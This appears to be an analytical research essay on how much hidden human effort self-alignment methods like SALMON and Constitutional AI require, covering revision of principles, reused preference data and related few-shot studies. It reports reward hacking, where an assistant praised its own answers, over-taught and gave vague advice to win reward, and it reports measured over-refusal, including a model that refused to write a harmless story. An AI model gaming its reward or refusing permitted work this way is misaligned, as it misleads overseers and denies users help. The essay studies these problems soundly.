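| Finished reward model, with principles suited to the test | 72.1% | 71.2% |

The reward model had nearly all of its accuracy on these tests before it was trained on any principles. The assistant that produced SALMON's machine-made comparisons was barely better than chance on harmlessness. The tests favour the human data because their questions come from the same source as HH-RLHF, and they don't measure resistance to reward hacking, where the principles helped most. They also provide little evidence of how the 320,000 preferences affected the finished assistant. Measuring that would require repeating the whole training without them and comparing the results.

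The zero in the middle row of that table is also a problem because it comes from using existing labels, which ordinary RLHF can do too. A team could train an RLHF reward model only on public preferences, with no principles and no self-alignment, and the entry under preference labels would still be 0.

### What Constitutional AI kept

Bai and colleagues make a more limited claim than Sun and colleagues, and it is accurate. They say they trained a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. The next sentence of their abstract could still mislead a reader, because it says that the only human oversight comes from a list of principles. That is true of harmlessness, but they relied on people throughout to make the assistant helpful.

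The human data they report includes:

- 135,296 comparisons in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response
- 42,496 prompts that crowdworkers wrote to bait a model into harmful behaviour
- worked examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons, which they put in the model's prompts

Anthropic trained its preference model, its term for a reward model, on helpfulness comparisons made by people and 182,831 harm comparisons made by a model. People supplied 43 percent of these labels, although the method is known for feedback from AI. The human comparisons presumably also trained the starting assistant, so they indirectly affected the supervised phase. That assistant wrote two answers to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts, and those answers made up about 27 percent of the supervised training examples.

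The baiting prompts are a less obvious kind of human help. They carry no labels, so using them is consistent with the claim, but a crowdworker who writes a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi has already judged that a model might do harm on that subject. Bai and colleagues had a model write another 140,335 such prompts from a few examples, so people wrote 23 percent of the combined set. For the reinforcement learning, they added nearly a million more machine-written prompts, about half on harm and half on helpfulness. With those included, people wrote about 14 percent of all prompts.

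The public version of Anthropic's data, as Meta lists it, has 122,387 comparisons on helpfulness and 43,966 on harmlessness. If those figures are a fair guide, Constitutional AI removed about a quarter of the human preference labels by having a model judge which responses were less harmful. Crowdworkers had also written the prompts meant to bait the model into harmful responses, and the method still used those.

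Bai and colleagues also collected 10,274 human comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness, which they used only to evaluate their models. Any method would need such comparisons, but they show that a project can avoid human labels for harm in training and still collect thousands of them for evaluation.

### New cost and total dependence

Whether reused human data counts as annotation effort depends on which of two quantities a paper measures. *New effort* is the human writing and labelling needed to repeat the project, given what is already available. *Total dependence* is all the human-made data that affected the trained model, whoever made it and whenever. A paper should report both and compare systems on one at a time. The second column of the table below covers the part of total dependence that new effort leaves out.

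| System | New cost | Reused human data |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | 41 items and about 650 words of other prompts | 175 seeds, 910 example pairs |
| Dromedary-2 | 23 principles, 10 negative versions, edits to exemplars | 320,000 preferences, about 157,500 prompts, 16 principles, 6 exemplars |
| Constitutional AI | 32 principles, worked examples | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, 42,496 baiting prompts |
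| LLaMA-2-Chat | 27,540 demonstrations, 1,418,091 preferences | up to about 1.5 million preferences, public demonstrations |

Reused data requires no new annotation only if other people can get it on the same terms. HH-RLHF meets this condition, but the helpful assistant that Bai and colleagues started from does not, because Anthropic never released it. An outside team would have to train its own, and the annotation effort required belongs in the first column for that team. Labels used to train a starting model also count towards total dependence, even if the new project never uses them directly. A set of labels used several times in a pipeline, like the helpfulness comparisons in Constitutional AI, counts once.

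New cost is the right figure for a team that wants an English-language assistant and has a small budget. HH-RLHF is free to download, so its labels should not count toward the team's total. A fair comparison would also let the RLHF alternative use free data, and would count only the *additional* labels it needed to match the self-aligned model. Meta chose to collect 1.4 million labels for LLaMA-2-Chat, which may be far more than that.

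Total dependence matters more when no such data exists, for example in a language with few public datasets. It also matters if future models take on tasks too hard for people to judge, which Sun and colleagues give as a motivation for SALMON. For those tasks, there would be no set of 160,000 reliable human preferences to download, because people couldn't evaluate the answers. A method that starts with human preferences has not yet shown that it can work without them, even if they were free in this case.

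## The work of revising prompts and principles after reading outputs

The figures above for new human effort cover only the finished text. To produce a principle, researchers write a draft, train a model with it or put it in a prompt, read some of the responses, decide what is wrong with them, and revise the draft. They may repeat this process many times.

Each round of revision depends on a person judging responses, and a preference label records the same kind of judgment. Suppose a researcher reads 40 responses, finds that many lecture the user, and adds a few words against lecturing to an existing principle. The annotation count doesn't change, but it would have risen by 20 if a crowdworker had read the same responses as 20 pairs and marked the better one in each.

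These judgements aren't interchangeable. A crowdworker only has to say which response is better, whereas the researcher has to work out what the bad responses have in common and find words that a model will follow. The resulting principle, though, applies to every later response. Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for developing Constitutional AI, and one was to shorten each round of changes by removing the need for new human labels when the objective changed. Rewriting principles is therefore a normal part of using the method.

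How long each round of revision takes depends on how the text is used. Researchers can test a new prompt in minutes by sampling a few responses. They can see the full effect of a reward model's principle only after reinforcement learning, because the assistant takes time to learn to exploit loopholes during training.

### SALMON's three added principles

In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that could earn Dromedary-2 a high reward without improving its answers. It often gave high-level advice when the user needed a concrete solution, and it frequently praised its own answers. It also tended to over-teach, for example by adding similar, unrequested examples after solving a maths problem. They wrote a principle against each habit, put all three in the reward model's prompt, and found them "markedly effective".

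According to a footnote, the paper's descriptions of these habits were written "based on our inspections". The paper doesn't say how many responses were read, how many drafts were discarded or how long any of it took. The main texts of the Dromedary and Constitutional AI papers don't give such figures either.

Rough limits on this work can still be estimated. The three principles imply at least two training runs, one that revealed the habits and one that tested whether the principles corrected them. The best results usually came after 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At several hundred responses per step, a run of that length produces tens of thousands of responses, so the researchers can't have read more than a small share of them.

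A few dozen responses could have been enough to reveal the first two habits, since the words "often" and "frequently" suggest that they were common. If a habit appears in a fifth of responses, someone who reads 20 at random has a 99 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). If it appears in one response in a hundred, they need to read about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

Even a thousand responses would be very few next to the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for LLaMA-2-Chat, so uncounted reading on this scale doesn't overturn the claim that SALMON needs far fewer human judgements. But people did judge the model's responses, and the zero under "preference annotations" leaves those judgements out. Reviewers who read so few responses will probably also miss rare failures.

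### The self-praise test

Sun and colleagues tested the remedy for self-praise on pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which a crowdworker had already chosen the better one. They added a short passage of self-praise to one response in each pair. It isn't clear from the description which one, but the scores far below 50 percent make sense only if it was the worse response. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the crowdworkers.

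| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on existing preferences | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Finished reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Finished reward model, principles against reward hacking | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Assistant acting as judge, asked about helpfulness | 68.4% | 20.0% |

With helpfulness principles in its prompt, the reward model wrongly preferred the response containing the praise in about five pairs out of six. With the added principles, it chose correctly nine times out of ten, without retraining or new labels. This is good evidence that a written prohibition can change what the reward model favours.

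The 89.8 percent score is weaker evidence that the reward model became a better judge. If the praise is always attached to the worse response, a judge can get every pair right by rejecting praise, without considering which answer is more helpful. A judge that ignored the praise would score about 72 percent, and none of these judges came close to 89.8 percent on ordinary pairs. On those pairs, the reward model scored 2.3 points lower with the added principles than with the helpfulness principles.

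The first two rows show that the reward model resisted self-praise much better before it learned from machine-made comparisons. The assistant that made those comparisons was itself easy to fool, at 20 percent, and the reward model may have picked up the weakness from it. The wording of the praise probably contributed too. It describes the response as natural, accurate and specific, among other things, and those words match the names of principles that the assistant used for its comparisons. A model that has learned to check for these qualities may credit a response for claiming them.

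If that explanation is right, inspecting the outputs and adding principles fixed a fault caused by replacing human labels with the assistant's own judgements. The fix would then be part of the work needed to replace the labels, and there would be a strong case for counting it as human annotation effort.

### Principles and settings outside the 31

The three added principles and the negative versions are outside the 31. The SALMON paper also prints three customised sets of principles. Sun and colleagues wrote two of them, with 11 principles on harmlessness and eight on honesty, for a side experiment. For the third, they reused nine of their 14 reinforcement learning principles in another side experiment, which aimed to reduce needless refusals.

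They were right to leave these sets out of the count for Dromedary-2, because they used them to train separate models. But a count of all the principles written for the project should include the 19 new ones, which raise the earlier total of 39 differently worded principles to 58, or 68 with the negative versions. Even that may be incomplete, because they tested the reward model with a principle that responses should be "straightforward and on-point", which is on none of the lists in the appendix.

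Some of the revision changed how often principles were used rather than their wording. During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three principles for each prompt, drawn at random from the 14. If all were equally likely to be drawn, each would appear for about 21 percent of prompts. Sun and colleagues manually raised the rate for the consistent reasoning principle on prompts that call for reasoning, and for the ethics principle on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They say only that they raised the rates "adequately", so the new values are unknown.

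Somebody also had to sort the prompts by type. The paper's list of limitations suggests that such choices weren't easy. It describes writing robust principles as intricate, because situations in training are unpredictable and principles can conflict, and it says the best principles may differ from task to task.

### Revisions in Dromedary and Constitutional AI

The same loop appears in the other papers. None of the changes below added to the number of annotations or principles the researchers reported.

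| Method | What researchers noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary | Replies were too brief or missed the question | Added verbose cloning, with its own prompt |
| SALMON | Some replies to non-English prompts were in English | Added a bonus for matching the user's language |
| Constitutional AI | The model wrote critiques when asked for revisions, and vice versa | Added worked examples to the prompt |
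| Constitutional AI | Replies were too harsh or contained stock phrases | Reworded some principles |
| Constitutional AI | Labels made after step-by-step reasoning were overconfident and led to extreme replies | Kept label probabilities between 40 and 60 percent |

Dromedary's change, an extra training stage, was the largest, but it only partly worked, as the finished model still had trouble answering questions directly and still invented facts. In one of the five exemplars, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun is (the paper's lead author), and the assistant replies that it doesn't have information about every person. When asked the same question, the finished model described Sun as a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun could easily spot that error, but an outside reader would have had to look it up.

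In Constitutional AI, too much training made the assistant overly harsh. The assistant also told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to all sorts of hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues tried rewriting the principles so that the model judging the responses would avoid accusatory or over-reactive ones. They judged "qualitatively", presumably by reading samples, that this improved the replies. Some of the published principles contain the new language.

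The setting in the last row also took more than one attempt. First limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and then narrowing the range to 40 to 60 percent helped more.

A second footnote in their paper, besides the one with the "ad hoc and iterative" remark, says that they did not design the principles carefully, in contrast to an earlier project at another lab. That suggests that no single draft took very long. Dromedary's principles give a similar impression. Sun and colleagues list adding or removing individual principles, to see what difference each one makes, as future work. If they had tuned the principles one at a time, they would probably have had some of those results already.

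On this evidence, the revision was informal and of unknown length. It doesn't point to a huge hidden effort.

Bai and colleagues put more documented work into checking whether a model could identify harm before they relied on one to do so. They wrote 217 difficult comparisons, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness, and combined them with 221 from an earlier project. People had decided which response was better in each comparison. The comparisons were not used for training, but they helped to justify using a model's labels in place of a crowdworker's.

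### Where earlier versions leave traces

The best way to find unrecorded revision is to compare two versions of the same text. Dromedary and Dromedary-2 use nearly the same long prompt to generate answers, and each paper prints its version in full. Dromedary-2 hardly changes the 16 rules. It replaces the assistant's name with a placeholder, moves the date of the assistant's knowledge from 2021 to 2022, and adds a seventeenth rule on languages. But it changes all five exemplars and adds a sixth.

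The published counts register the two additions and miss the five rewrites.

One rewritten exemplar looks like a response to bad outputs. In Dromedary's exemplar about alpacas, the assistant begins its answer by announcing what it knows from Wikipedia about the alpaca's family. The two failures that Sun and colleagues print, on New York's weather and on Zhiqing Sun, both open with "Here is what I know about". The model had apparently learned the phrase from the exemplar and was using it to introduce irrelevant or false answers. The Dromedary-2 version drops the announcement and starts with the alpaca. Sun and colleagues give no reason for the change, and they may have made it only to suit a new style of answer.

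Several other kinds of trace are worth looking for:

- **Reports of trial and error.** "We found", "we noted" and "in preliminary testing" usually mean that someone tried something, looked at the result and made a choice. They are often in footnotes or appendices.
- **Leftover names.** Dromedary's prompt still calls the assistant Watson, its former codename, which dates the text to before the final name.
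- **Selected samples.** Sun and colleagues describe the sample responses in their appendix as "cherry-picked", so somebody read more of them than the paper prints.
- **Commit histories.** A code repository can record each change to a prompt file and its date. This helps only if the developers kept the file there while they were working on it. If they uploaded everything on release, the history begins with the final draft.

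Traces can show that people revised a text, but they are a poor measure of how much work the revision took. Candid researchers report more of their revisions, so ranking papers by the number of visible revisions would penalise researchers for being candid. A paper without traces may describe a method that worked the first time, or its developers may have left out their failed attempts.

### A timed case of prompt development

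Researchers rarely record prompt development as it happens. One exception is in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, where lead author Schulhoff documented the development of a single prompt, which took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours.

The task was to find signs of "entrapment" in posts from an online forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is a desire to escape an unbearable situation combined with a belief that there is no way out. Two trained people had labelled 221 posts for entrapment. Schulhoff used 121 of them for development and kept the other 100 for testing.

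Progress was measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment) and recall (the share of entrapment posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At first the score was 0 because the model's answers weren't in a usable form. It kept offering mental health advice to the person who had written the post. Schulhoff spent eight steps trying to get it to produce a label, and solved the problem by switching to another model. The first prompt to be scored reached 0.40. It caught every case of entrapment, but three quarters of the posts it flagged were false alarms. Adding ten labelled posts as examples raised the score to 0.45. The best prompt eventually reached 0.53, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.38.

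Most of the effort went into 32 steps of trying different prompting techniques, and many of the prompts did worse than the best one so far. Small gains were hard to trust because rerunning the same prompt could change the score by as much as 0.04, nearly the whole gain from the ten exemplars.

In the most instructive step, Schulhoff noticed that the model had wrongly flagged the twelfth post, asked it for an explanation, and added the faulty reasoning to the prompt as an example of what not to do. Because the model was flagging too many posts, Schulhoff also told it to count only *explicit* statements of entrapment. The score fell to 0.36, although this line of work later led to a better prompt. The instruction also departed from what the clinical experts meant by entrapment, because a person can feel trapped without saying so.

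A principle written to fix one problem can cause another. "Avoid over-teaching" is a sensible response to unwanted maths examples, but it could also discourage the model from giving a student a useful explanation. To catch this, the writer has to read more outputs, from different prompts.

A count in the style of SALMON would include Schulhoff's finished prompt and its exemplars, but not the 20 hours, the discarded prompts or most of the labelled posts used for development. It would be a mistake to multiply those 20 hours by 31 principles, because *The Prompt Report* offers the case as an illustration, with one person working on one difficult task. Schulhoff also had an answer key, so a program could score each new version within minutes. No such key exists for whether an assistant gives vague advice, so somebody has to read the responses, and a test may require a training run. Each revision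 therefore takes longer, which may lead researchers to make fewer of them.

Reading outputs can also change the reader's standards. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they partly discover those criteria by grading. Some revision of principles is therefore unavoidable. Sun and colleagues, for example, could hardly have written a rule against self-praise before seeing a model praise itself.

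### Guidelines that the model writes

The SALMON footnote about inspections also suggests reducing them by having a language model summarise the patterns of reward hacking. *Self-Guided Defense* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) went further by having a model write its own safety guidelines. Its method, SGASA, deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as a lesson for police trainees.

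In the original version, the model received ten prompts from a dataset, five harmful and five similar-looking but harmless, and wrote guidelines for telling them apart. It then answered the same ten prompts with a guideline provided. A guideline passed if the model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. Once ten guidelines had passed, the model generated about 5,000 more prompts, and Wang and colleagues trained it on a few hundred of its own filtered responses. In a 2026 revision, the model wrote one guideline, rewrote it over four rounds using its own errors, and chose the best version by its own score.

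The model therefore drafts the principles, reads the responses and then rewrites the principles. A count of human-written principles would be zero, and this time no researcher has to read a batch of responses before each rewrite.

People still decide what counts as an error. They label five prompts as harmful and five as harmless, and with so few examples, one bad label could distort the guideline. They also write the instructions for producing, checking and refining guidelines. In the original version, they also chose the test for refusals, which looks for phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot assist". That test is easy to run, but it would misclassify an answer that begins "Sorry to hear that" and goes on to help. In the revision, people also checked some of the outputs, and their results differed from the automatic scores by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

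They also have to decide whether the outcome is acceptable. One model in the revised study, with 8 billion parameters, gave safe responses to 49 percent of disguised harmful prompts before training and 90 percent afterwards. The share of harmless lookalikes it answered fell from 97 to 83 percent. Whether that trade is good depends on who will use the model and for what, so the model's own score can't determine it. In one printed case, the model reasoned that it should write a harmless story and then refused to write it. An automatic check can record the refusal, but somebody has to read the reasoning to see that the model reached the right conclusion and didn't act on it.

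Self-checking is least useful when the model has the fault it is looking for. In SALMON's test, the assistant acting as judge preferred the self-praising response in 80 percent of pairs. If Sun and colleagues had relied on the model to find faults in its own answers, it might well have approved of the self-praise. A specific instruction to look for self-praise would probably have worked better, but someone would have had to notice the habit first. Bai and colleagues raise a related concern that their own method, by reducing the need for human feedback, makes it easier to release systems that people have not properly tested or observed.

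## Whether uncounted tuning changes the results

Uncounted revision undermines a claim about supervision only if the results depend on it. Suppose one team writes 16 principles in an afternoon without seeing any responses, while another reads responses and revises its 16 over twenty drafts. If the two assistants are equally good, the extra drafts were unnecessary, and "16 principles" fairly states what the method needs. If the revised principles produce a clearly better assistant, some of the supervision came from reading outputs.

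No self-alignment project seems to have made this comparison. Sun and colleagues left to future work even the simpler check of adding or removing Dromedary's principles one at a time. The closest evidence comes from earlier disputes about prompts and labelling rules, and from a few models trained on different sets of principles.

### Tuned and true few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Much like self-alignment papers, papers on few-shot learning claimed that five or ten labelled examples could replace thousands. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that many of these results relied on a much larger labelled set used to choose the prompt. They call this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must use them to choose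 the prompt as well.

Perez and colleagues measured the difference on fact retrieval, where a model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The test covers 41 relations, such as birthplace, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. They ran it on nine models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, with five examples per relation. To choose a prompt, they hid one example, showed the model the other four, and measured the probability it gave the hidden answer. They repeated this for each example and picked the prompt with the best average. They also tried a variant in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

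Prompts chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt. They closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one, which implies that the whole gap was roughly 6 to 12 points. The whole gap is more relevant here, because an average prompt is the experiment's closest equivalent to a principle written without any tuning. This estimate is probably a little too high, since Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its test score, and a prompt can score highest partly by luck.

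The choice was also unreliable. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time, and raising the number of examples from five to 40 did not clearly improve this.

Uncounted tuning can change which method looks best. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks, averaged about 77 with its best settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings using only the 32 training examples, the average fell to about 73, below PET, an older method it had appeared to beat.

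Their rule is therefore to count any example that helps a researcher choose a method's prompt, settings or training objective as part of that method's data. They similarly describe choosing prompts by trial and error and manual evaluation as a use of human supervision. That description fits how researchers revised the principles in SALMON and Constitutional AI, and under the rule, the responses those researchers read would count as data.

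### Using several prompts instead of the best one

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, accept that a few labels can't reliably identify the best prompt, but argue that finding it is unnecessary. In their method, PET, a person writes several prompts for one task. PET trains a separate model with each prompt on the few labelled examples, combines their predictions to label a larger set of unlabelled text, and trains a final classifier on the result. This is close to self-alignment, where people also write short instructions and models produce most of the training labels.

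Schick and Schütze wrote 23 prompts for each of three tasks: sorting news stories by topic, predicting star ratings from reviews, and sorting questions by subject. They used either 10 or 100 labelled examples. Individual prompts varied widely in performance, but PET consistently did better than even the best one. Using four prompts worked nearly as well as using all 23. Adding nonsense prompts made little difference, even when they outnumbered the real ones.

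They then tried PET on RAFT, a set of 11 practical tasks. Each task has 50 labelled examples and hidden test answers, so they could not tune prompts on a larger labelled set. PET averaged 69.6, against 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. It did much worse than people on some tasks, including detecting hate speech in tweets (48.3 against 72.2).

This is good evidence that prompts can work without a large tuning set. It is weaker evidence that they can work when written without feedback, because Schick and Schütze had learned which style of prompt works from their three earlier tasks, where they could check the answers. Perez and colleagues treat tuning on other datasets as a separate setting, and say its results can't be compared directly with those of true few-shot learning. The same problem affects SALMON's principles, which Sun and colleagues wrote after building Dromedary, so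 even their first draft drew on outputs they had already read.

Self-alignment has some of PET's protection against bad wording. Constitutional AI and SALMON both draw principles at random from a list, so one badly worded principle has a limited effect. But random sampling can't supply a principle missing from the list, such as one against self-praise if the first draft omitted it.

### Validation labels in weak supervision

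Weak supervision is an older way to reduce manual labelling. People write rules, such as "if the review contains 'refund', mark it negative", and a program applies them to thousands of texts. A model then trains on these labels, which take little effort to produce but are error-prone.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five such methods on eight datasets. The methods' developers had used validation sets of 178 to 12,000 human-labelled examples for purposes such as deciding when to stop training, although the methods appeared to need only rule-made labels for training.

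The validation labels were essential. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with rule-made labels, the trained models were barely more accurate than the rules. When they skipped the rules and trained an ordinary model on the validation labels, it beat the weakly supervised models in almost every case. About ten labels per class were usually enough for the ordinary model to match weak supervision on classification tasks, though weak supervision still did better with fewer than five.

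These labels are easy to overlook because the model never trains on them directly. Something similar can happen in self-alignment when people decide when to stop reinforcement learning. If they read responses from several stages of training and keep the best version of the model, their judgements affect the result but aren't included in the annotation count.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that the earlier datasets were too easy. On one of their harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, an ordinary model needed more than 1,000 labels to match a system built on 209 keyword rules. So the saving in annotation effort can be real, even though Zhu and colleagues were right about how researchers had measured it.

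Zhang and colleagues also measured how much revising their rules helped, which is rare. The rules classified relations between chemicals and proteins in research abstracts. After consulting a doctoral student in neuroscience, they changed some of the keywords and made seven rules take account of the distance between the two names in the text. The rules' precision rose from 55 to 63 percent. Measured by F1, an ordinary model needed about 800 human labels to match the results from the original rules and about 1,600 to match those from the revised rules. The improvement in accuracy was smaller. The revision therefore doubled the apparent saving on F1, and counting the rules would not have shown why.

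The researchers wrote the rules for two other datasets after inspecting labelled examples, 24 for one and 250 for the other. Those examples are also part of the human input, although they are few compared with the labels the rules made unnecessary.

### How far these results carry over

The precedents show that hidden tuning can add several points and sometimes account for a method's entire advantage, but we can't infer from them how much it adds in self-alignment.

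Most of these tasks are classification or fact retrieval, where a program can check outputs against known answers. Open-ended replies have no answer key, so researchers may do less tuning and gain less from it.

Perez and colleagues also tested old models, versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that only predicted text. A model trained to follow instructions may be less sensitive to phrasing. This is more of a problem for applying their results to SALMON, where an existing assistant judged the responses, than to Dromedary, which started from a base model.

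A prompt in these experiments directly affects the answer being tested, whereas a principle affects the model's answers through thousands of training examples. The effects of odd wording may average out across those examples, but reinforcement learning can also amplify them through reward hacking.

### Models trained on different principles

More direct evidence comes from training the same model on different sets of principles. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles in the critique and revision phase of Constitutional AI and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They expected a longer list to produce more varied behaviour but did not measure this.

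In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and another on 15 of those principles. They chose the 15 with a statistical method that removes overlapping principles.

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
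| Needless caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Cutting nearly three quarters of the principles did almost no harm and improved resistance to jailbreaks. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar result for using principles to predict people's preference labels, without training an assistant. Using more than 20 to 30 principles improved predictions little, and on one dataset made them worse, because weaker principles outvoted better ones. But refined principles predicted the labels significantly better than unrefined ones.

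The effect of wording is harder to predict. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a model apply 185 principles to conversations in which people had already chosen the better response. Positively worded principles ("most reliable") had 27 percent higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). The pattern largely reversed after training, when the models did best on negatively worded principles, such as one against aggression, and badly on broad positive ones about benefiting humanity.

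Most of these principles differed in content as well as wording, so the content may explain the reversal. But if wording is the cause, a team without test results would have good reason to choose positive phrasing, and would learn only by testing its trained model that the model follows positively phrased principles less well.

### One general principle

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, come closest to testing principles that nobody tuned. They wrote nine versions of one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They say they chose the wording "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to optimise it.

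They also wrote 20 principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. They labeled the same pairs of responses with the general principles and with the specific ones, then trained a reward model on each set of labels, so only the principles differed. The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and were better at detecting ordinary harmful content. The general principles did poorly on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where the reward model scored the safer answer higher only about 60 percent of the time. This is understandable, because that trait has no obvious connection to the good of humanity.

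Kundu and colleagues then used the general principles and a broader set of questions to train an assistant. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as one trained on the principles from Constitutional AI. So an untuned list can have most of the same effect, at least for broad harmlessness.

However, the successful assistant's reward model also learned from 97,706 human comparisons on helpfulness. Without those comparisons, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, so Kundu and colleagues used the 250-step version in a later comparison. They did not change the principles, but they chose the stopping point after looking at results, which is the kind of hidden supervision that Zhu and colleagues found. The general principles worked on the problematic traits only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters.

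### When seeing outputs makes principles worse

Reading outputs doesn't always lead to better principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on two lists of ten principles. A language model inferred one list entirely from people's choices between pairs of responses. Half of the other list came from people's written reasons for such choices, and half from values people had stated in a survey before talking to any model in the study.

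The two trained models scored almost the same on standard tests of general knowledge (62.1 and 62.4 percent) and social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the model trained only on principles from observed choices made harmful or violent suggestions 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the other. That difference is much too large to come from the sample of prompts alone, but the researchers classified the replies themselves and trained only one model on each list.

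Bell and colleagues' explanation is that people comparing everyday responses rarely see a dangerous one. Principles based on those comparisons therefore focus on matters such as directness and style. A researcher who revises principles only after reading ordinary outputs will overlook the same dangers. Someone who writes principles without seeing any outputs has to imagine what could go wrong, and may forbid things the model hasn't done yet.

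The study's survey suggests that coverage matters more than the quality of any one principle. People had no significant preference for either list when they rated principles individually, but when they saw the complete lists, 41 of 51 personally preferred the one that included stated values.

Differences between lists can also be subtle. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave models distinct personalities using about ten handwritten statements for each, which they refined after testing early models. Two of the personalities were broadly similar, one devoted to human flourishing and the other to love for all living beings. Both made the model less arrogant, but the flourishing version showed more concern for ethics and flattered less, while the loving version was gentler. Maiya and colleagues detected these differences by having another model judge 25,000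 responses, and they suggest using the results to guide the wording of the statements.

The choice of measure therefore affects whether principles appear to matter. *MedConstBench* (2026), which compares ten models under four constitutions on medical ethics, found that scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and barely changed, while scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice changed most. A test on which every model already does well would give the false impression that any list of principles is good enough.

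### An experiment with blind principles

A direct test could work as follows:

1. Ten teams receive the same one-page description of the assistant and have one day to write up to 20 principles. They see no outputs from the model.
2. An eleventh team writes a first draft under the same conditions. It then revises the draft as often as it likes, using a separate set of prompts, and logs every response it reads.
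3. The organisers train the same base model on each list, including the eleventh team's first draft, and once with no principles at all. They fix the training method and the stopping point in advance.
4. Raters who don't know which list produced which response compare the assistants on prompts that none of the teams has seen.

The eleventh team's first draft matters because that team might simply be better at writing principles. Comparing the draft with the final version isolates what revision added. The ten blind teams show how much results vary when nobody revises.

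One useful summary is the share of the benefit that blind principles achieve:

share = (B − N) / (R − N)

N is the score with no principles, B the average score of the blind teams, and R the score with revised principles. If N is 40, B is 58 and R is 60, the blind teams average 90 percent of the gain from the revised principles. If their individual scores also run from 50 to 66, some teams beat the revised principles without reading any outputs, and the revision looks unimportant.

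The average could still hide a serious difference in rare failures. With 500 test prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 4 points in either direction, which is precise enough for judging overall quality. But if a fault appears in 2 percent of responses under the blind principles and 1 percent under the revised ones, 500 prompts will produce about ten cases against five, a difference that could easily be luck. The test therefore needs extra prompts aimed at particular faults, including self-praise, needless refusals and dangerous advice. The organisers should choose these faults before seeing any results, or they will test only for those the eleventh team happened to fix.

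No such team could write completely blind today, because most of its members would have used chatbots, would know their annoying habits and could look up published constitutions. That is acceptable for finding out what a new team needs today, but it makes the experiment a poorer guide to Dromedary in 2023, when its developers had fewer examples to borrow from.

The design needs 13 training runs, or 26 if the organisers repeat each one to see how much results vary by chance. These runs are affordable with a small model but expensive with one the size of Dromedary-2. But results from a small model might be misleading, since Kundu and colleagues found that some effects of general principles appeared only at the largest model size they tried.

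Based on the evidence so far, the blind lists would probably come close on overall quality but do worse on habits peculiar to the model, such as the self-praise in SALMON. They might do better on rare harms if the eleventh team read only ordinary conversations. If these predictions hold, most of the value of revision would come from a few observations about what the model was doing wrong.

A developer could run a version of this test that takes much less work by saving the first draft of the principles and training one extra model on it. Comparing that model with the final one would show whether the project's own revisions changed the results, though not how other teams would have done.

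## Converting both methods to hours, money and information

Sun and colleagues call their table of totals for Dromedary and earlier assistants a comparison of "annotation cost", but it contains neither hours nor prices. To compare costs, both methods have to go through the same sum:

total hours = Σ (nᵢ × tᵢ) + D + R

Here nᵢ is the number of items of one type, such as preference labels, demonstrations or principles, and tᵢ is the time it takes to produce one. D is the time people spend drafting and revising, and R is the time they spend inspecting outputs. For a principle, tᵢ covers only writing out the final wording, and time spent on earlier drafts counts toward D. An hour spent reading responses to fix a principle counts only toward R.

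Papers on both methods usually report nᵢ and little else. Readers can estimate the missing tᵢ for preference labels and demonstrations, because several projects have timed people doing similar work.

### How long a label takes

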